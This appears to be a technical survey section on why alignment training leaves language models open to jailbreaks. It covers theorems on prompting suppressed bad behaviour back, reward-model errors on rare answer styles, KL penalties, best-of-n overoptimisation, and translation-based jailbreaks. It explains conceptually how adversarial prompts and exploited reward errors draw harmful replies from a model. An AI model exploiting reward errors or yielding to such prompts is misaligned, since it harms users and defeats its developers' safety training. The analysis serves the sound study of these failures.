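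The result depends even more on the assumption about the attacker. Total variation is one of the distances that Su and colleagues allow, and under it every point in the safety zone lies within 0.01 of the harmful zone when p is 0.01. An attacker who can shift one percentage point of probability from safe to harmful replies therefore succeeds against every model, regardless of the zones' volumes or how few harmful replies there are. The definition of the adversary limits how far a query can move the output, but gives no reason to expect that any query moves it in the direction the attacker needs.

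*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) gives some support for that expectation. It proves that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are almost always surjective, which means that every possible output is produced by some input. In principle, then, for any sentence there is an input that would make the network produce it. But the proof lets the attacker set the network's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model, to any values, and chatbot users can only pick tokens from the vocabulary. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so they reach only finitely many points on the simplex, and the proof doesn't establish that any of those points is harmful.

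Su and colleagues also argue that harmful replies outnumber safe ones, because the training corpus contains a great variety of harmful text and developers can't write an equally varied set of safe replies. But developers don't have to write that set, because a model composes its own refusals, and its safe replies can include warnings, background information and offers of other help. There may therefore be as many distinct safe strings as harmful ones.

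With p at 0.01, however, many refusals would do little to weaken the bound unless safe replies outnumbered harmful ones by about a hundred to one. The harmful zone fills most of the simplex once slightly more than 1% of the listed replies are harmful. If 20 of the 1,001 replies are harmful, it fills more than 99% of the simplex.

A more serious problem is that the count depends on how someone lists the replies. In the case with 5 harmful replies, listing each of them in 100 wordings makes 500 of the 1,496 replies harmful. With γ_s at 1, the bound then jumps from 3% to almost 100%, even though the model and its probability of giving harmful help haven't changed. A finer list would also change γ_s, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one list to another.

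It isn't clear which replies belong on the list. A language model gives every string some probability, including nonsense, which contradicts the assumption that only a few possible replies are off the subject. The list therefore needs a probability cutoff below which a reply counts as impossible. But a cutoff high enough to remove the nonsense might also remove every harmful reply of a well-aligned model, and the theorem assumes that those replies remain.

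### Prompting a suppressed behaviour back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derive the attacker's power from how a model's probabilities change with its prompt. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it would write. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt brings it back.

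They start by writing the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component with weight w, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. For a model trained on both abusive and polite forums, for example, P₋ might be the distribution of text from the abusive forums. A prompt s changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = w/(1 − w) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

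A prompt that is much more likely to come from P₋ than from P₊ makes the model continue as P₋ would.

The theorem requires the two components to stay distinguishable. For text sampled from P₋, each further sentence must on average add more than some positive amount D to log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)), however much text has gone before. After k sentences, the average log ratio is then more than kD. Since some prompt must do at least as well as the average, there is a prompt of k sentences that multiplies the odds of P₋ by more than e^(kD). (The paper's own symbols for w and D are α and β, but β already stands for the price of the KL penalty here.)

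Suppose the odds of P₋ start at e⁻¹⁰, the 4.5 in 100,000 from the example with a correct reward, and D is 2. Three sentences from such a prompt raise the weight of P₋ to at least 1.8%, five to 50% and seven to 98%. In Su and colleagues' terms, the distance ε grows with the length of the prompt. If P₋ always gives harmful replies, three sentences are enough to move the model past a threshold of 0.01.

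Wolf and colleagues state the result as a prompt length. Let b be a negative number that the average score of P₋ never exceeds, whatever the prompt. To bring the whole model's average score below b + t, for a small tolerance t, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/D) · (log(1/w) + log(1/t) + log 4)

With t at 0.1 and the values above, the attacker needs about 6.8 sentences, or seven in practice. This number depends on the weight w only through its logarithm, so safety training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would force the attacker to add only about three and a half sentences.

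A further theorem shows that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ will work if the log ratio doesn't vary too much from one sampled text to another. For a success rate of at least 1 − δ, a sufficient prompt length is twice the length above or 4σ²/(D²δ) sentences, whichever is greater, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance per sentence. With δ at 0.1, the second figure is about 5 sentences if σ/D is 0.35 and 40 if σ/D is 1.

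### How well the theory fits a real model

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to display the negative side of agreeableness, then prompted the ordinary chat model with text sampled from this copy. As the prompt got longer, the chat model's distribution came to resemble the copy's, and its average behaviour turned negative. The turning point calculated from the fitted values was about three sentences, close to where the change happened.

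Across the LLaMA models and behaviours they tested, they estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and D at 5 to 20. With t at 0.1, these values give a guaranteed prompt length of about one to seven sentences, even though a log(1/w) of 30 means the bad component has a weight of only 1 in 10¹³.

These values are rough. To estimate D, the researchers used the ordinary chat model in place of the well-behaved component, and its distance from the badly behaved copy stayed at 20 or more as the prompt grew. In the experiment on changing behaviour, they used the chat model in place of the whole mixture, and its distance from the badly behaved copy shrank towards zero. The chat model can't exactly match both the well-behaved component and the whole mixture. The observed change in behaviour doesn't depend on either match, but the agreement between the measured and predicted lengths does.

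The researchers also estimated D for the pretrained model, which had no alignment training, and got a fifth of their estimate for the chat model. From this they conjecture that preference training might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to pick out with a prompt. The first effect lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, while the second shortens it. If the bad component had a weight of 10% before training and D then rose fivefold, training would have to reduce the weight below 1 in 100,000 before the attacker needed a longer prompt than at the start.

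### System prompts, conversations and several samples

Developers often place their own instructions before the user's text. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a long enough adversarial prompt also overcomes these instructions, and that the extra length needed grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In the experiment, the default instructions delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

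The model's own replies have a similar effect in a conversation. An aligned model will probably refuse an early harmful request, and its next reply then depends partly on that refusal. Since a refusal is more likely under P₊ than under P₋, it lowers the odds of P₋, and the user has to add more text to raise them again. The theorem guarantees success in a conversation if the user adds enough text to offset everything the model has said. With the ratio of 1.5 between the upper and lower estimates of D for agreeableness, three aligned replies of five sentences each would require more than 22 extra sentences, which the user can spread over several turns. A bad reply left in the conversation helps the attacker, because it raises the odds of P₋ for the next one.

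Best-of-N sampling is an even weaker defence in this framework, because it adds only (log N)/D to the guaranteed prompt length. With D at 2, choosing from 16 replies adds about 1.4 sentences. The theorem assumes that replies are chosen by their true behaviour score, so even a reward model with no errors would give the same limited protection. Once nearly every reply comes from P₋, there may be no good reply to choose.

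### Which behaviours the theorem covers

Any distribution can be split into two components, so assuming a mixture does not by itself restrict the model. The stronger assumption is that P₋ behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, which requires something like a consistent character. In support, Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work describing language models as mixtures of personas, and their own finding that LLaMA models represent positive and negative examples of a behaviour in separate clusters.

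A bad behaviour can have a nonzero probability without fitting this description. If each sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, whatever the earlier text contains, then no prompt makes the model more harmful. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because long runs of mostly harmful sentences become exponentially less likely as they get longer, so no component with a fixed weight could keep producing them. For prompting to bring a behaviour back, the behaviour must have a positive probability and the prompt must also be evidence that more harmful text will follow.

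Real models respond strongly to context, so purely random slips are an unrealistic extreme. But the published experiments concern agreeableness and opposition to immigration, attitudes that a few sentences can display. Instructions for something dangerous may need to stay accurate for pages to be useful, whereas the theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. The theorem's prompt also consists of text from P₋. An attacker may not be able to write that text without already knowing the answer, though text that merely shows a willingness to help with harm might shift the model just as far.

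## Why a small average reward error can still produce a harmful model

Learned reward B in the earlier table was wrong about only one training reply in a thousand, yet ideal training on it produced a model that gave harmful replies a third of the time. The paper that Lukas summarises, which he wrote with five co-authors, generalises this kind of example with theorems about when a small average error guarantees a good model and when it does not.

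### Safe and unsafe data

Let D(x,y) be the share of the training data in which the prompt is x and the reply is y. (The previous section used D and ε for other quantities.) Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned reward. The average error is the typical difference between them on the training data, as a fraction of the range of the true reward:

average error = E_D |r̂(x,y) − r(x,y)| / (max r − min r)

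Regret is the true reward lost by using a given model instead of the best possible one. Here it also runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the regret of the worst possible model.

Suppose we set a limit ε on the average error and a limit L on the regret. D is safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a model with a regret below L, assuming that training finds the best model for that reward. A single counterexample makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas calls such a case an error-regret mismatch, where the learned reward has a low error on the training data but the best model for it has a high regret.

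Developers can't measure the average reward error directly, because they see comparisons and not true rewards. They can measure the loss on those comparisons, and the paper shows that a small average error keeps this loss small, along with many other common training losses. A learned reward that serves as a counterexample would therefore also have a small loss on the developers' comparisons.

### When every reply has some data

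By the first theorem, if D gives every possible reply a positive probability, a small enough ε makes D safe.

For a single prompt and a model that always gives the top-scoring reply, the proof is short. Let y\* be the best reply and ŷ the reply that the learned reward ranks first. To rank ŷ first, the learned reward must have closed the true gap between the two, so its errors on them add up to at least r(y\*) − r(ŷ). In the average, each error counts in proportion to how common the reply is. A regret of L therefore requires an average error of at least L times the probability of the rarest reply, and D is safe whenever

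ε < L · min D(y)

The general theorem, which covers many prompts and several decisions in a row, has further factors, including 1/√2. Lukas reports that its bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

With ten equally common replies and L at 10%, an average error below 1% is enough. But there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of exactly 100 tokens (see the previous section). The rarest of them has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁷¹, which no test could confirm. If a reward model scored a million randomly drawn replies perfectly, a developer could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that it would score fewer than about three in a million such replies wrongly.

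### The answer-style example

In practice, developers have to accept some fixed average error. Whether D is then safe depends on how well it covers the ways a model can behave badly.

Lukas describes a chatbot whose developers train the reward model to score refusals highly when a user asks how to build a bomb. A harmful answer could be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one of these styles will be very rare in the training data. The reward model could then overrate harmful answers in that style with almost no increase in its average error, and a model trained on that reward could learn to give those answers.

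The corresponding theorem concerns any policy with a regret of at least L whose replies make up less than ε of the data. Its proof only needs one faulty reward function. Let r̂ equal the true reward everywhere except on the replies that this policy gives, and let it give those replies the highest score that the true reward gives to anything. The error on each of them is at most the full range of the reward, so the average error is at most the policy's share of the data, which is less than ε. The bad policy now gets the highest possible score on every prompt, so it is optimal for r̂. (It may tie with a good policy, but a slightly higher score breaks the tie.)

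Collecting more data on the neglected style can't make D safe if there are enough styles. Suppose there are 10,000 styles and no reply belongs to two of them. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one style has a share of at most 1 in 10,000. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that style makes D unsafe. Adding data on it reduces the other styles' shares, and even a perfectly balanced dataset gives each style at most 1 in 10,000. In general, if there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no replies in common, every possible D is unsafe.

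Ten thousand styles are easy to reach, since fourteen independent yes-or-no features, such as whether the answer rhymes or uses bullet points, produce 16,384 combinations. At an average error of 1%, a hundred styles would be enough. Strictly, no two bad policies can ever give the same reply to the same prompt, but chatbots that misbehave only on harmful requests would give the same answers to ordinary ones. The example therefore works best if D and the regret cover only harmful requests.

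### An exact condition for a simple case

When there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the paper also gives an exact test. D is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. For a single prompt where every refusal has a true reward of 1 and every harmful reply has a true reward of 0, the list is short:

- the refusals together make up more than ε of the data, and
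- each harmful reply makes up more than ε of the data.

If refusals are too rare in the data, a learned reward can underrate all of them while adding little to its average error, and a harmful reply then ranks first. Safe data therefore need enough refusals as well as enough harmful replies. With ε at 1% and 50 possible harmful replies, developers could satisfy every inequality by giving just under 2% of the data to each harmful reply and just under 2% to the refusals as a group. With 100 harmful replies, they would need more than 101% of the data, which is impossible.

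The inequalities generally depend on the true reward, so developers could use them only if they already knew the reward they were trying to learn.

The simple case also shows how much the theorem depends on the reward model's freedom to score each string separately. The second inequality applies to individual replies, whatever their style. The paragraph in the previous section with 3.5 billion equivalent wordings would by itself make every D unsafe for any realistic ε, because a reward model could give low scores to all but one of those wordings and a very high score to the last. An error across a whole style is more plausible than an error on one wording, since a network could fail to recognise harmful content in an entire unfamiliar language, but the theorem applies equally to both.

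### What the KL penalty changes

The results so far assume that the model can move any distance from the reference model without penalty. Real preference training penalizes this movement, and the penalty can make a large difference.

Suppose that for some harmful request the reference model nearly always refuses and writes one particular harmful reply with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The true reward of this reply is 1 below that of a refusal, but the learned reward puts it 2 above. The learned reward is correct on refusals, so it is wrong by 3 points on one reply in a million, and its average error is about 3 in a million. Ideal training then gives

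odds of the harmful reply = 10⁻⁶ · e^(2/β)

| β | Probability of the harmful reply after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a million |
| 0.5 | 55 in a million |
| 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 0.145 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

The same error is harmless at one setting and disastrous at another. (The value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.)

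The comparisons would provide little evidence of the error. If both replies in each pair come from the reference model, about two pairs in a million contain the harmful reply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would choose the refusal in 73% of those pairs, but the learned reward predicts 12%. A dataset of a million comparisons for this one request would have about a 14% chance of containing no such pair.

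Lukas and his co-authors prove a positive and a negative result for training with a penalty. If every reply has some data, as before, a small enough average error guarantees that the trained model has lower regret than the reference model, provided that the reference model wasn't already the best choice under the penalty. The negative result is for KL-penalised training on comparisons. Data sampled from the reference model are unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference model gives a low enough probability to at least one bad reply. This condition is easy to meet, and Lukas expects real language models to satisfy it because they concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible replies.

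It may seem odd that a reply becomes more dangerous as the reference model makes it rarer, since the KL penalty ought to suppress rare replies most. It does, but only logarithmically. For a reply of reference probability p to become as common as refusals, the learned reward must put it ahead by about β log(1/p). If its true reward is 1 below that of a refusal, the learned reward is then wrong by 1 + β log(1/p) on a share p of the data, and the average error is

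p · (1 + β log(1/p))

The rarer the reply, the larger the required reward error, but its effect on the average shrinks much faster than the error grows. With β at 0.1, a reply with a probability of 10⁻⁶ needs a lead of 1.4 points, which gives an average error of 2.4 · 10⁻⁶. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the required lead rises to 4.6 points, but the average error falls to about 6 · 10⁻²⁰.

### Limits on how large a mistake can be

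The theorem applies to extremely rare replies only if the learned reward can give them extremely high scores. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives its own impossibility example for KL-penalised training, in which one reply's learned reward grows without limit, but calls this unrealistic for a neural network. It also shows that if the scores have a fixed bound, training has a performance guarantee even when the data cover only some of the possible policies.

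If reward scores are bounded, only harmful replies within a limited range of probabilities are dangerous. Suppose no harmful reply can score more than 2 points above a refusal and β is 0.1. Ideal training can then multiply the reply's odds relative to a refusal by at most e²⁰, or about 485 million, so replies rarer than about 2 in a billion can't become as common as refusals. Replies much more common than one in a million would probably appear in a million labelled samples for that request, so the dangerous replies are those between these two probabilities. With β at 1, the largest multiplier is only 7.4. A reply would then need a reference probability of about 12% to become as common as refusals, and labellers would have seen it often. Real datasets contain far fewer replies for each request, so the upper end of the range is higher in practice unless the reward model generalises from other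 requests.

The KL penalty allows such a large multiplier because it depends on the logarithm of the change in probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes it too weak to prevent a model from exploiting errors in its reward. They measure the distance between a model π and the data with a coverage coefficient:

C = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

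In the example with β at 0.1, the KL divergence from the reference model is only about 14, but C is about a million. Huang and colleagues prove that C controls how well a reward's accuracy on the reference model's replies carries over to the trained model's replies. Apart from a constant, the average error on the trained model's replies is at most the square root of the product of (1 + C)/2 and the mean squared error on pairs of reference replies. In the example, (1 + C)/2 is about 500,000 and the mean squared error is about 18 in a million, so the bound is about 3 points, which is the full size of the mistake.

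They propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to C. Under their combined penalty, with the same faulty reward and β still at 0.1, the harmful reply's probability rises only from 1 in a million to about 18 in a million. To reach 50%, the reply would need a lead of about 50,000 points. The average error would then be about 0.05, and making the reply rarer would no longer reduce it. The argument from rare replies therefore depends partly on the form of the penalty. The stronger penalty also holds back rare replies that are excellent and that the reward rates correctly.

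Other theoretical work on coverage supports this. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that optimising an imperfect reward under a chi-squared penalty can improve the true reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which uses the learned reward without adjustment, with a pessimistic one, which lowers the scores of replies where the data leave the reward uncertain. In such analyses, guarantees for greedy policies require data that cover every policy the training might choose, while guarantees for pessimistic policies require good coverage only of the comparison policy.

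### How fast errors grow in the tail

A reply of probability p needs a lead of about β log(1/p), so the risk depends on how fast the largest errors grow as replies get rarer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Such errors eventually outgrow β log(1/p), whatever the value of β. They prove that some models then have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence close to zero, but no more true reward than the reference model.

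Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper bound, the best model's true reward then grows without limit as β shrinks. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. Assuming independence also excludes the case discussed here, in which the largest errors fall on harmful replies.

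They then looked at real reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model called Starling scored 16,000 replies sampled from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found none with enough reward to outweigh the KL penalty. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 points of average reward for a KL divergence of 13.35, so the gain would exceed the penalty only if the penalty's weight, β, were below about 0.002.

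This is mildly reassuring about nonsense strings, but not about rare harmful replies. A sample of 16,000 replies would have less than a 2% chance of containing the harmful reply from the worked example. A reward model whose scores look normal in such a sample could still score that reply wrongly.

### Would training produce such a reward?

The theorems prove that a bad reward function with a small average error exists. They don't establish how likely training is to find it. Lukas concedes this and notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. In his definition, the procedures that produce the reward and the model are black boxes.

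A worst-case standard like this is more justified for reward functions than for machine learning in general, because preference training moves the model towards replies with high scores, including replies that score highly by mistake. An image classifier with an error rate of 1% could also make all its mistakes on one kind of picture, but its mistakes don't change which pictures it receives, and people use classifiers successfully. This difference doesn't make the bad reward function any more likely, though.

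An example by Huang and colleagues comes closer to an actual training procedure. There are four possible replies and n labelled pairs. The reference model writes a safe, mediocre reply half the time, and each of two rare replies with probability 1/(2n). One rare reply is excellent and the other is worthless. There are only two candidate reward functions, and they differ in which rare reply gets the high reward. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, so the fitting procedure may return the wrong one.

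With n at 10 and β at 0.1, ideal KL-penalised training on the wrong reward function gives the worthless reply about 94% of the probability and lowers the average true reward from 0.30 under the reference model to about 0.03. This failure requires only data that fit two simple reward functions equally well, not a bizarre reward function. But the example rules out generalisation, because nothing about the other replies helps to tell the two rare ones apart.

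A reward model for language can generalise from one style to another. If it has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in English, French and German, it will probably penalise them in Dutch as well, even if the comparisons contain no Dutch. When it does generalise, ten thousand styles give it far fewer than ten thousand independent chances to make an error. If it recognised meaning perfectly in every style, the number of styles would not matter.

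Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a toy problem in which generalisation works. The true reward depends on a single hidden direction in a space of many dimensions, and a small network learns it from noisy examples. They prove that many of the network's neurons learn the direction, and then bound how much true reward the resulting model loses. Lowering β brings more reward but also amplifies the network's errors, so their bounds support only a limited range of β. The guarantee is possible because the reward depends on only one direction, which lets the network use what it learns from common examples to score rare ones. Whether harmfulness has a comparably simple structure inside a reward model is an empirical question.

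Real reward models generalise imperfectly across styles. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote benchmark items in ways meant to preserve their meaning or at least the correct ranking, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation. Leading reward models often became much less accurate, and sometimes did worse than guessing. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way fell from 84.6% to 75.3% accuracy on the safety items. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

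They also trained a version to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on safety items dropped less when the items were altered, from 78.9% to 73.1%. But it was slightly less accurate than the standard model on the altered items, so more consistent scoring did not mean more accurate scoring in this case.

These drops in accuracy make errors on unusual styles quite plausible. They don't show the specific error the argument needs, because most of the changes affected both replies in a pair, while the answer-style example requires a harmful reply in a rare style to score higher than a refusal in an ordinary one. A large drop in accuracy also doesn't imply large errors in the scores, since many small errors could reverse the same number of rankings.

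The theorems also fix D before training starts, but developers can collect new comparisons as the model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model trained on the original model's replies becomes unreliable as training moves the model away from them. Retraining the reward model along the way, with more weight on replies that the current model is more likely to write, improved results on summarisation and chat tasks. But this method reuses old comparisons, so it can't supply information about a style that none of them contains.

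New comparisons could correct the reward error. If the model began answering in the cat-emoji style, labellers would mark those answers down in the next round. In the worst case, another style would replace it each time, and developers might need thousands of rounds. If each correction generalised to similar styles, a few rounds might be enough. None of this can happen unless training first finds a reply that the reference model writes once in a million times, and whether it does depends on how it searches.

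### From a harmful model to a jailbreak

Even if training produced such a reward, the result would not look much like a jailbreak. The chatbot in Lukas's example gives harmful answers, in an odd style, to anyone who asks a plain question, whereas deployed models usually refuse such questions and give harmful answers when someone finds a suitable prompt.

The definition of regret makes the mismatch worse, because it averages over prompts. Consider a model that complies with every harmful request in one unusual phrasing and behaves perfectly otherwise. If that phrasing makes up one prompt in a million, the model's regret can be as low as about one in a million, which would satisfy any practical limit L. An attacker can use the phrasing every time. Data could therefore be safe in the sense of the theorems and still produce a model that is easy to jailbreak. To rule out jailbreaks, the definition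 would have to limit the regret on the worst prompt, and developers would then need good coverage of rare prompts as well as rare replies. (A large space of possible prompts could also cause jailbreaks without any error in the reward.)

Prompts that ask for a rare style are one link between the theory and real attacks. In the worked example, the KL penalty at β = 1 kept the probability of the harmful reply at 7 in a million because the reference model hardly ever wrote it. Suppose an attacker asks for that style directly, and the reference model then writes the harmful reply half the time. If the learned reward still scores that reply 2 points above a refusal, ideal training gives it a probability of 88%, compared with 27% under a correct reward. The penalty no longer keeps the harmful reply rare because the attacker's prompt has made it common in the reference model.

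Translation is a real case of this kind. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. This increase could be explained by the reward model overrating harmful answers in those languages, or by the reward model scoring them correctly when the language model had not been trained to refuse in those languages.

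To tell these explanations apart, someone with access to the developers' reward model could score harmful replies and refusals to the translated prompts. If the refusals score higher, this reward error can't explain the attack. If the harmful replies score higher, the developers could repeat preference training twice, once changing only the reward, to correct it for those languages, and once keeping the faulty reward but adding more prompts in those languages. If the faulty reward causes the attack's success, correcting it should make the attack succeed less often, while training on more prompts with the faulty reward should make the model more harmful. If the model only lacked practice at refusing, adding prompts under a reward that favours refusals should be enough.

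## How search strength determines whether rare bad outputs are found

A harmful reply that a model writes once in a million times does no damage until a search finds it. That search could be a developer training the model to score well, a user or provider drawing several replies and keeping one, or an attacker trying different prompts.

| Search | What it changes | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
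| Training | The model | Learned reward minus the KL penalty |
| A provider draws n replies and shows one | Which reply the user sees | Learned reward |
| A user draws n replies and keeps one | Which reply the user keeps | Whatever the user wants |
| An attacker tries many prompts | The prompt | The chance of a harmful reply |

When the learned reward rates a harmful reply too highly, training or the provider's selection among replies can result in a user receiving it just by asking plainly. Jailbreaks instead come from users who sample repeatedly and attackers who search for prompts, neither of whom needs to know the learned reward.

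### How many draws a rare reply takes

If the harmful replies to a prompt have a total probability of p, the chance that n independent draws include at least one of them is, as before,

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

where the approximation holds for small p. In the earlier example, a correct reward left harmful replies with a probability of 4.5 in 100,000. A user who draws 10,000 replies then has about a 36% chance of getting a harmful one. An even chance takes about 15,000 draws, and a 95% chance about 66,000. If p is one in a million, 10,000 draws succeed only 1% of the time. (Success rates measured over many requests follow a different curve, because p varies between requests.)

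The number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/p, while the prompt length in Wolf and colleagues' theorem grows only with log(1/p). But this is only the length of a successful prompt, and an attacker may need many attempts to find one.

### Picking the best of n replies

To see how far best-of-n sampling moves the distribution, rank the reference model's replies by score and let u be the share that score lower than a given reply. If no two replies tie, best-of-n makes that reply n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies:

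KL = log n + (n−1) · E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n

since E[log u] is −1/n for the best of n draws. Ties only make the divergence smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit. It is 1.8 for 16 replies and 8.2 for 10,000.

Best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely, because u is at most 1. With 10,000 draws, it therefore returns a one-in-a-million reply at most 1% of the time, however much the reward model overrates it. In the example with β at 0.1, ideal KL-penalised training raised the probability of such a reply to 99.8% with a KL divergence of about 14, and best-of-n would need nearly three million draws to reach the same divergence. A change this large from training can also be hard to see in the average KL divergence across prompts, which is only about 0.014 if the request makes up one prompt in a thousand and the model stays the same on all the others.

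Whether a larger n is good or bad depends on how the reward model ranks replies. Suppose again that the reference model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and that 0.1% of its replies are in a harmful style that the reward model wrongly scores above a refusal. Best-of-n then picks a harmful reply if at least one of the n draws is in the overrated style, or if every draw is an ordinary harmful reply. This happens with probability (1 − 0.999ⁿ) + 0.799ⁿ.

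| Replies drawn | Chance that the chosen reply is harmful | Upper limit on KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 25 | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |

At first, more draws help because they make a refusal more likely to be among the candidates. Beyond about 25 draws, they mostly increase the chance of finding the error. The average learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation.

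### Measured overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves on GPT-3-type models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They labelled comparisons with its preferences, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. They could then score every reply with both the smaller reward model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

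With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true reward gained:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the true reward would peak at about 1,400 draws and return to its starting level at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

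According to Gao and colleagues, random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in true reward. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selection would sometimes favor replies that scored well by luck, but the true reward would keep rising. They attribute most of the fall to replies unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

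Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true rewards, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure across methods.

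Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as standard best-of-n draws more answers, while a version that penalises unfamiliar answers keeps improving. These experiments measured general quality or correctness, and a fall in either doesn't mean that replies became harmful.

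### How much search the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far developers should optimise when they have M comparisons. In their model, every reply's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is at most K and every reply suits every prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

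σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

The data set a limit because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and give no information about any others. The best of 2M independent draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, therefore raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and much smaller learned reward models, and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. The peak true reward grew roughly with √(log M). But with the smallest learned model, log M fitted the results almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

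In this theory, searching further than the data support neither helps nor hurts, because the learned reward is the best estimate the comparisons allow and so scores an unlabelled reply as average. The true reward falls only if the reward model overrates replies for which it has little data.

### The best possible trade-off

Monteiro Paes and colleagues work out how much reward ideal KL-penalised training gains. The result follows in one step from r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where π\* is the ideal trained model. Averaging both sides over replies from π\*, and subtracting the average over replies from π_ref, gives

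reward gain = β · [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this formula as a correction to the older rule that reward grows with the square root of KL. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve, the two agree and the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL).

If the learned reward is wrong, the formula gives the gain in learned reward, but the true reward may fall. In the one-in-a-million example with β at 0.1, the two divergences are about 13.8 and 6.2, so the learned reward rises by 2 points while the true reward falls by 1.

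In the experiments mentioned in the first section, best-of-N came close to the theoretical optimum. But they estimated that optimum from 10,000 sampled replies per prompt and used an N of at most 10,000. A sample of that size would miss a one-in-a-million reply 99% of the time, and the estimated gain in the example above would then be zero instead of 2. Best-of-N can therefore look nearly optimal when the real optimum is a reply that appeared in neither the sample used for the estimate nor the search.

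### Why larger samples find larger errors

For a fixed average error, a rarer reply can have a larger error. Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of ε², all of it from one reply that each draw has probability 3/n of producing. The error on that reply is then ε√(n/3), and n draws include it about 95% of the time. With ε at 0.05, 300 draws would probably include a reply with an error of 0.5 points, and 30,000 draws one with an error of 5 points.

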